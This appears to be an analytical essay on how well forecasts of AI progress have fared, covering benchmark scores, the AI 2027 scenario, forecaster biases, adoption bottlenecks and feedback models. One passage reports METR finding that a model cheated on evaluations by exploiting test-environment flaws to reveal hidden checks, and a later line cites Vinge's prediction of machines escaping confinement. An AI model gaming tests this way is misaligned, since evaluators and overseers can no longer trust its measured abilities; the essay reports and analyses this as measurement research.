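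FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on when respondents answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares those who answered before and after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast from before the announcement, for a date a year away, was a clear underestimate and was out of date before the year began. Similar respondents who answered afterwards, with one more data point, gave much higher forecasts that were close to the right answer.

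The best-known optimistic forecast, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Published in April 2025, the scenario describes AI automating its own development in 2027. In early 2026, its creators' own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

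The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. The AI Futures Project grouped them by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. The average of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. Both are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for task horizons is even less certain, because METR's measurements ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario but 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error.

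The year 2027 was not necessarily the median forecast of the scenario's creators, either. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that by publication they expected it to take longer. They moved their dates later again at the end of 2025, and Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, as quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’*.

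The direction reversed in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's even-odds date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that actual progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution by November, even with the settings of the author who expected the fastest progress.

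How badly the model failed depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and near 1.3 the model's error would be much smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions were corrections forecasters should have made months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration.

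The leaders of AI companies tended to predict developments too early, though Todd thinks only by a little, since what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Their boldest predictions are still unresolved. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%.

Forecasters have also been broadly right about the wider economy so far. Todd and most others expected no large effects on economic output or employment by 2026, and he finds none. Longer-range forecasts are also cautious. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. Under moderate progress, they expected economic growth to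 rise by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the 2026 forecasts is little reason to trust these longer ones, because a forecast of no change would also have been right.

### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

The most familiar explanation for underestimates is exponential growth bias, the tendency to picture compound growth as a straight line. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers by intuition. Often two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

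Stango and Zinman found in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that people who made larger errors about compound interest borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between households. Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Americans perceived the growth in infections as roughly linear. Telling participants how to avoid the error raised their growth estimates and their support for social distancing.

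The bias is therefore real, but these experiments tested unaided intuition, whereas tournament participants have days to answer and can use a spreadsheet. If the bias caused the errors about AI, the forecasts should show a recognisable pattern, and the task-horizon questions are one place to look for it.

Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months before April 2026. It would have grown by 0.75 hours in the four months before April, and extending that growth in a straight line would have given a forecast of about 3.1 hours for the end of the year. A forecaster who correctly assumed exponential growth but used the older, seven-month doubling time would have predicted 3.4 hours. The panel's medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, so its year-end forecasts are consistent with either mistake.

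The panel also forecast when a model would first reach eight hours at 80% success, and the explanations differ over that longer horizon. A straight line from 1.5 hours through each group's year-end forecast reaches eight hours on the following dates.

| Group | Year-end 2026 forecast | Straight line reaches 8 hours | Group's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | mid-2028 | 2028 |
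| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | spring 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answers fit a straight line, as we would expect from exponential growth bias. The experts and the public expected even slower growth, so something besides this bias must have lowered their forecasts. They may have thought that progress would run into obstacles, or that METR would struggle to measure such long tasks. The comparison is rough, because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same people.

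Exponential growth bias explains forecasting errors less well outside AI test scores. Carbon capture is a growing quantity, so the bias should have made forecasts too low, yet they were at least 32 times too high. For falling costs, the bias would make forecasts too low, as the hydrogen forecast was, because a straight line falls further than a curve that drops by a constant percentage each year. But the difference over two years is tiny. If the cost of hydrogen falls by 10% a year, a straight line puts it at 80% of its original value after two years, and the true figure is 81%. That difference is too small to explain a forecast of $4.50 when the result was $7.50.

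Errors about AI don't all fit the tendency to underestimate exponential growth either. An analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Computing power is a standard example of exponential growth, so that tendency should have led forecasters to underestimate it. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

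### Habits from slower questions

Superforecasters earned their status on questions where the best answer was usually that little would change. Sempere suggests that this could have taught them habits that work badly for a technology like AI. The way forecasters are scored can reinforce these habits.

In his example, a catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. A careful forecaster correctly says 2% every year, while a careless one always says 0%. In a quiet year, the careful forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.02² = 0.0004, and the careless one's is zero. In a year with a pandemic, the careful forecaster scores 0.98² = 0.9604 and the careless one scores 1. A single pandemic outweighs up to 98 quiet years, so the careful forecaster scores better in the long run. But the chance that ten years pass without a pandemic is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so anyone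 who chooses between the two by their scores after a decade will probably choose the careless one.

A habit of predicting little change helps explain why superforecasters gave the AI results lower probabilities than the experts did. It also fits their lower, and therefore better, forecasts for carbon capture. But it cannot explain why even the superforecasters expected 32 times too much carbon capture, since it should have prevented such an overestimate.

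More broadly, forecasters may have taken their base rates from the wrong reference class. They might have judged AI by slower technologies, and hydrogen by a faster one such as solar panels. This could explain errors in both directions, but only because one can choose the reference class after seeing the result. To test it, researchers would have to record, before the outcome is known, which comparisons forecasters use. Forecasts for climate technology would also have been too high if they were built on companies' announced projects and price targets, though that is conjecture.

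### Expecting the old trend to return

Todd blames much of his own error on often placing his forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it did. The panel's seven-month doubling time suggests that many others relied entirely on the older trend.

Weighting the two trends was not necessarily a bias, because a recent speed-up can be noise. It can be the best available policy and still produce a wrong forecast in a particular case. Forecasters can also err in the other direction, as they did on Metaculus when they expected more growth in computing power than occurred. It would be a bias to keep expecting the old trend after enough contrary evidence had arrived. The panel's forecast from spring 2026 is more open to this criticism than Todd's from 2025, because METR had already published estimates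 of the faster trend in January.

Like the habits of superforecasters, this explanation mainly accounts for underestimates. It would explain an overestimate only where progress had recently slowed and forecasters expected it to pick up again.

### Equal steps that are not equally hard

Todd also thinks he misread percentages. If a model's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the next few points to take as long as the last few will underestimate how fast the score rises. But doubling must stop before 100%, and near the top of a test each further point tends to be harder to gain, because the remaining problems are the most difficult or have faulty answers.

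Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts errors in both directions within AI. Forecasters who treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain would underestimate gains on tests with low scores and overestimate them on tests with high ones. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified, which had by far the highest starting score. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%. But the written reasons suggest that some respondents knew about the shape of the curve and still overshot. They argued that scores usually climb steeply once they start to rise, and that SWE-bench Verified would soon approach its ceiling of about 90%.

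A better scale should make past progress look more regular. Statisticians often convert a share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches both ends of the percentage scale. The table applies log-odds and Todd's doublings to the FrontierMath scores, assuming the later score covers comparable problems.

| Period | Score | Percentage points | Doublings | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
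| o3's announcement, December 2024 | 2% to 24% | 22 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| The following year | 24% to 40.7% | 17 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| January to September 2026 | 40.7% to 94% | 53 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Progress was uneven on all three scales. The log-odds changed more than three times as much with one announcement as in the whole of the next year, and four times as much in the nine months after that. A forecaster who had read the percentages perfectly in December 2025 would still have had no steady trend to extend. Misread percentages can explain part of the error on tests, but not the errors on hydrogen, which the tournament measured in dollars, or carbon capture, which it measured in tonnes.

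### How much can a few related questions prove?

How strongly the four AI results in the 2022 tournament suggest bias depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would give 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together. If the outcomes overlapped as much as possible, the chance of all four would equal the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts. A result that a group gave at least an 8.6% chance would not be strong evidence of bias.

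The same problem limits what more benchmarks can add. If n forecast errors all have the same variance and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, which is only an illustration, this equals 1.3. With a hundred questions it is still only 1.4. Epoch AI notes that scores on the tests in its survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Several later results are related to the tournament's as well, because the panel, Todd and the AI Digest survey all cover parts of the same acceleration.

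Older evidence doesn't support the idea that experts always underestimate AI. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 experts about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

The safer conclusion is that most broad panels underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests between 2022 and 2026, and partly repeated the error after the first surprises. Better evidence about a general bias would have to come from questions whose answers don't all depend on the same AI models. Some of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030, including ones about labour force participation, global temperature and the share of electricity from solar and wind.

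## Why is uneven progress hard to forecast?

Forecasters can predict an indicator accurately and still misjudge the outcome people care about. For example, someone who predicts an AI model's exact score on a programming benchmark may still misjudge how much new software reaches users, because releases also depend on testing, approval and demand. Fast change makes forecasting harder still, because a benchmark can stop being a useful measure before the forecast comes due, and two forecasters may mean different things by the same milestone.

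### Capability, deployment and social effect

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that AI forecasts often mix up. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use it in common products or ordinary work. The social effect begins when that use measurably changes productivity, employment or security. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

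In 2026 the stages moved at very different speeds. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 41% to 94% between January and September. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that rate, adoption would double in about 28 months, compared with four to seven months for the task horizon.

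The speed of AI deployment depends on how it is measured. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July, more than three times the figure for those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025. Revenue includes consumers and foreign customers, so it covers a different group from the Census question. The two measures would also diverge if firms that already used AI began to use it much more, because the Census measure counts each firm once, regardless of how much AI it uses.

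Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A forecast of new software releases based on coding activity would have been far too high, and a forecast of downloads based on releases would also have been too high.

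The public seems to distinguish between AI's ability to make major scientific discoveries and its ability to do their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the survey. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect employment.

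The staff are also more likely to report large time savings, with 59% saying a task takes a quarter of the time or less when they use AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Someone who forecasts the whole economy from the staff's experience will probably expect too much, at least in the short run.

### How a slow step limits the whole

Suppose a company needs eight weeks to write and test the code for a new feature, then two weeks for a security review. If AI makes the coding and testing ten times faster but leaves the review unchanged, the first stage takes 0.8 weeks. The total release time falls from ten weeks to 2.8, so the whole process is only about 3.6 times faster.

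In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for several values.

| Share of the process AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If a project takes eight weeks of coding and two weeks of review, making the coding ten times faster leaves the review taking up 71% of the remaining time. Halving the review to one week would then make the whole process 5.6 times as fast as it was originally, while making the coding instant without shortening the review would make it only 5 times as fast. AI tests mostly measure how well a model does the steps it can already do, but the overall result depends at least as much on the steps it can't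 do, which few tests measure.

The same formula offers one possible explanation for the software figures. If coding had become 2.8 times faster and made up about 36% of the work behind a release, the whole process would be 1.3 times faster, which matches the rise in releases. But the 2.8 comes from the largest increase, 180%, which measures activity rather than speed. Developers may also have written code that nobody needed, which would explain the downloads better than slow review would.

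AI research has slow steps of its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the evidence on automated research leaves out real-world bottlenecks, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. They cite a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The estimate rose to only 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The forecasters therefore thought a threefold speed-up was unlikely even if AI gained that ability, as one would expect if they thought the remaining steps would stay slow.

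### Will the slow steps stay slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption will spread AI's economic effects over decades, as it did with electricity. They say people and institutions have to reorganise their work before they can benefit from a new ability, and move especially cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. The historical evidence for electricity is strong. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

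The main reply is that AI differs from electricity in ways that could remove some of the bottlenecks. A company can send new software to its customers almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, for example by rewriting a company's old software or training its staff, which are steps that now slow adoption. On this view, p in the formula rises as well as s.

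Neither side has decisive evidence yet. The slow rise in the number of firms using AI fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but AI companies' revenue grew much faster than most forecasters expected. Signing up for a chatbot takes far less effort than reorganising a factory, so ChatGPT's early growth is weak evidence of how long the slowest steps will take. The reply mainly concerns systems that could do most of the reorganising themselves, so it can't be tested with today's adoption figures.

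Forecasters also have a poor record of judging which tasks will remain difficult for AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who assumed in a 2013 economics paper that computers could only do what programmers had written explicit rules for. Systems that learn from data soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation.

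Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those. This leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would save 30% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so they would become 15% cheaper, which is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.
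- Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%.

Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but expects AI to learn many tasks that it can't do at all today. Those new tasks alone wouldn't produce a boom, though. If both the share of affected tasks and the share worth automating doubled, the result would be about 3.2% over the decade. Much larger effects would require bigger savings per task as well, or new products that this calculation leaves out.

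For tasks that AI can't do yet, there is no trend to extend, so Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that some learning algorithm can do them. He estimates that discovering such an algorithm would take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a bound on the useful computation that evolution could have performed, and that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He spreads the probability of discovery evenly over the powers of ten in between. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of discovery by then. Erdil halves the 20% figure to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher than 10% because more computing power could compensate for a worse algorithm. The even spread is an assumption, and putting more of the probability near 10⁴⁵ would give a much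 lower number.

### When the measure stops working

A test reaches saturation when scores are so high that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a test may saturate before the end of a three-year forecast of its scores. After a score of 94% on FrontierMath, even a much better model can gain only six more points, so a chart of the scores would show progress slowing when it might be speeding up.

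Faulty questions can lower the maximum achievable score further. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore score as little as 84%. The AI Digest respondents' forecast of 88% was higher than that, so the faulty checks may explain part of their error. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

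Correcting a test makes its scores harder to compare over time. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Scores from before and after the update are therefore based on partly different questions.

An average can also hide a weakness in the ability that matters most. Sarma and colleagues cite an index by Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The total can double while one area barely improves, and AI will still be unable to do a job that depends on that area.

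METR's task horizon has a ceiling for a different reason. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks than that. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data, and its position there depends on a handful of results. This is why METR distrusts its estimates above 16 hours.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In some cases, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to reveal hidden checks. Its estimated 50% task horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

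| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide.

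The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of counting rule alone changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. A forecast of 40 hours would have been much too high under the standard rule and much too low under the other two.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its competitors partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for judging the model's risks, but a conclusion that relies on the trend can't be evidence that the trend continued.

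### Definitions that move dates by decades

In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for two similar milestones were 56 years apart. AI Impacts defines the first, "high-level machine intelligence" (50% chance by 2042), as AI that can do every task unaided, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor" (50% chance by 2098), means that machines could be built to do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers.

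Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the surveyed researchers predicted it would come much later. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may explain part of it.

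Respondents may have answered the second question as if it were about deployment, picturing hospitals and courts replacing their staff. Sarma and colleagues describe the question that way, but its definition covers only whether such machines could be built. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind the hardest parts of a job, which "task" does not.

The gap shrank from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, based on these dates and those that Sarma and colleagues report for earlier rounds. All the dates moved earlier, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than any single date. Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year.

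One remedy is to pool the answers to both wordings. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and suggests reporting that the median expert considers automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This prevents readers from taking either median as a precise date. But respondents treated the two questions very differently, so the pooled figure is hard to use for anyone who needs to know about only one of them.

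Differing definitions also distort comparisons between surveys and forecasting sites. A site such as Metaculus has to write criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and probably makes its forecast dates earlier. If a site's median date is ten years earlier than a survey's, its forecasters may be predicting a milestone that is easier to reach.

### Asking what the panel will say

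Even a careful survey question can measure something other than what its organisers report. In the first results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of that progress.

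titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the two differ. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is slower. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error. This average is the best answer under that rule, so an expert who believes 23% should write 36%. If the institute had scored answers by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%.

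The calculation also works backwards. If every expert had followed the question exactly and made the same assumptions about the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance on average. If they had all misread the question as asking for their own probability, that average would be 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Others probably misread it too, since the question described each scenario in detail and was three and a half pages long, but nobody can tell how many.

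The institute corrected its report and defended the method, arguing that the forecast can be scored by counting the panel's votes in 2030, even though people may disagree then about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence, and titotal largely agreed. His proposed fix would still allow the forecast to be scored. The survey would first ask for each expert's own probability of rapid progress, then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if progress really were rapid.

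### Questions that survive

A good forecasting question about a fast-moving technology needs rules for what happens when its measure fails. Each of the invented examples below covers one stage.

| Stage | Question for the end of 2028 | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will an AI model complete at least half of a named set of 40-hour software tasks? | Cheating counts as failure; if any model passes 90% before 2028, a named harder set replaces this one |
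| Deployment | Will at least 40% of US firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI? | A change in the Census wording voids the question |
| Social effect | Will US output per hour have grown by more than 3% a year since 2026? | The official figures available in mid-2029 decide |

The organisers should name the replacement measure before they know which answer it will favour, and test the same models on both sets of tasks so that old and new scores can be compared. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell after it changed its tasks in January, and without such a comparison a forecaster could easily have mistaken this for faster progress. When there is no replacement, an answer such as "16 hours or more" is less precise but still correct.

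Using several indicators is safer than relying on one, provided they don't all fail together. Five public coding tests share most of their weaknesses, since models may have seen the problems in training. A private test, a count of software releases and a survey of firms have different weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tests that add new questions every month and problem sets that developers never see.

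Asking separately about AI progress and its effects shows where forecasters disagree. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when rapid AI progress would arrive and, separately, how AI would affect people's ability to make difficult decisions and think creatively. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes experts' estimates of the economic effects of different speeds of AI progress. In the fastest scenarios, the experts thought US growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be in the labour force. A reader who expects slower progress can set those estimates aside without rejecting the experts' view of how AI would affect the economy.

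Forecasts of capability and adoption need to be combined carefully because the two may be related. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than three years after it becomes able to. If the two are independent, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is at least 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. If early capability always came with fast adoption, because a more capable AI helped to deploy itself, the chance would be at least 25%. If companies and regulators were unprepared for early capability, the chance could be below 6%. Anyone who forecasts both stages should therefore also state how long adoption would take if the capability came early.

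## Can anything be forecast if a technology speeds up its own development?

Trend forecasts assume that the growth rate doesn't depend on how advanced the technology already is. That assumption fails if AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. It then becomes largely impossible to predict how capable the technology will be several years later. Forecasts of the chips, power and buildings it will need, and of what people will try to do with it, are less affected, so some writers go too far in concluding that prediction must stop altogether.

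### The argument for a limit

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted this passage and drew a conclusion about forecasting from it. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, called the explosion the Singularity and described it as a point where "our models must be discarded". His argument has three steps:

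- Machines become able to improve machines.
- Each improvement speeds up the next, until events move too fast for people to understand.
- People therefore can't say anything useful about what happens afterwards.

Forecasts of the date have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open. But a missed date doesn't prove that a technology can't speed up its own development.

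Machines have long helped to improve machines. Engineers were already designing computer chips with software when Vinge wrote, and no intelligence explosion followed. The outcome depends on whether the help grows faster than the remaining work gets harder. Vinge acknowledged this and described an alternative future in which hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work.

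The last step of the argument is the weakest. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves. Vinge himself predicted, for example, that superhuman machines would escape from physical confinement and that laws against building them would fail. If those predictions deserve any credit, some of our models still apply to such machines.

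### When growth depends on the level already reached

The simplest model of feedback is

dA/dt = k · A^(1+β)

The technology's growth rate, as a share of its level A, is k · A^β, where k sets the initial speed and β describes how the growth rate changes as A rises.

- If β is negative, further progress becomes harder faster than the technology helps, so the growth rate falls. A still rises.
- If β is zero, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential.
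- If β is positive, the growth rate rises with every improvement.

Starting from A = 1, the solution for any β other than zero is

A(t) = (1 − βkt)^(−1/β)

With k = 0.7 a year, the technology at first grows at a rate that would double it in about a year.

| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 4,100 |
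| 0.5 | 2.4 | 11 | no finite value |

After one year, the highest value is only 30% above the lowest. A forecaster also has to estimate k from the same data, which makes β even harder to identify. A technology with no feedback (β = 0) and a k of 0.77 would reach 2.2 after one year, the same as one with β = 0.25 and a k of 0.7. After five years, the first would reach 47 and the second 4,100.

A positive β produces an infinite value because each doubling takes less time than the one before. With β = 0.25, every doubling is 16% shorter than the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 5.7 years. With β = 0.5, they fit into 2.9 years. No real technology can double infinitely many times, because its supply of chips and power is finite. The equation leaves out those limits by treating k and β as constants. At least one of its assumptions must therefore fail by the date when the value becomes infinite,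 and the equation gives no information about what happens after that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this model to answer Good. In that model, growth accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in the level of the technology raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages an elasticity, and in the equation above it equals 1 + β. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers have found values well below one. Good assumed AI would be different when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. It may be, since AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. But diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could still outweigh that path.

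Progress could become too fast for people to understand even without self-amplifying growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI systems' total research effort is growing 25-fold a year or more, compared with about 4% for people. If they are right and the AI total one day equals the human total, the combined effort would grow about 13-fold in the following year, even if AI's own growth rate never changed. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which growth can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. The speed of progress alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a technology is accelerating its own development.

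### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would automate programming. The model gave a roughly 40% to 45% chance that the task horizon would follow an accelerating curve, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Such a curve follows the feedback equation with a β of about 0.15. The model also added a speed-up for AI's help with research, so even its "exponential" version accelerated.

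In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, much of it about the curve's mathematics. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting level. A reader who lowered the starting task horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the model's most likely date for superhuman programming was still in 2026.

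He also objected that the 10% reduction had little justification and that the original model treated it as certain. Changing it to 5% moves the point at which the task horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 90. After one year, the task horizon would have grown 7.7-fold with the 10% reduction, 6.9-fold with 5%, and 6.3-fold with none. These differences are far smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model, so the data could hardly have been used to tell which was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same historical measurements. They matched the measurements about equally well, but one gave an infinite task horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

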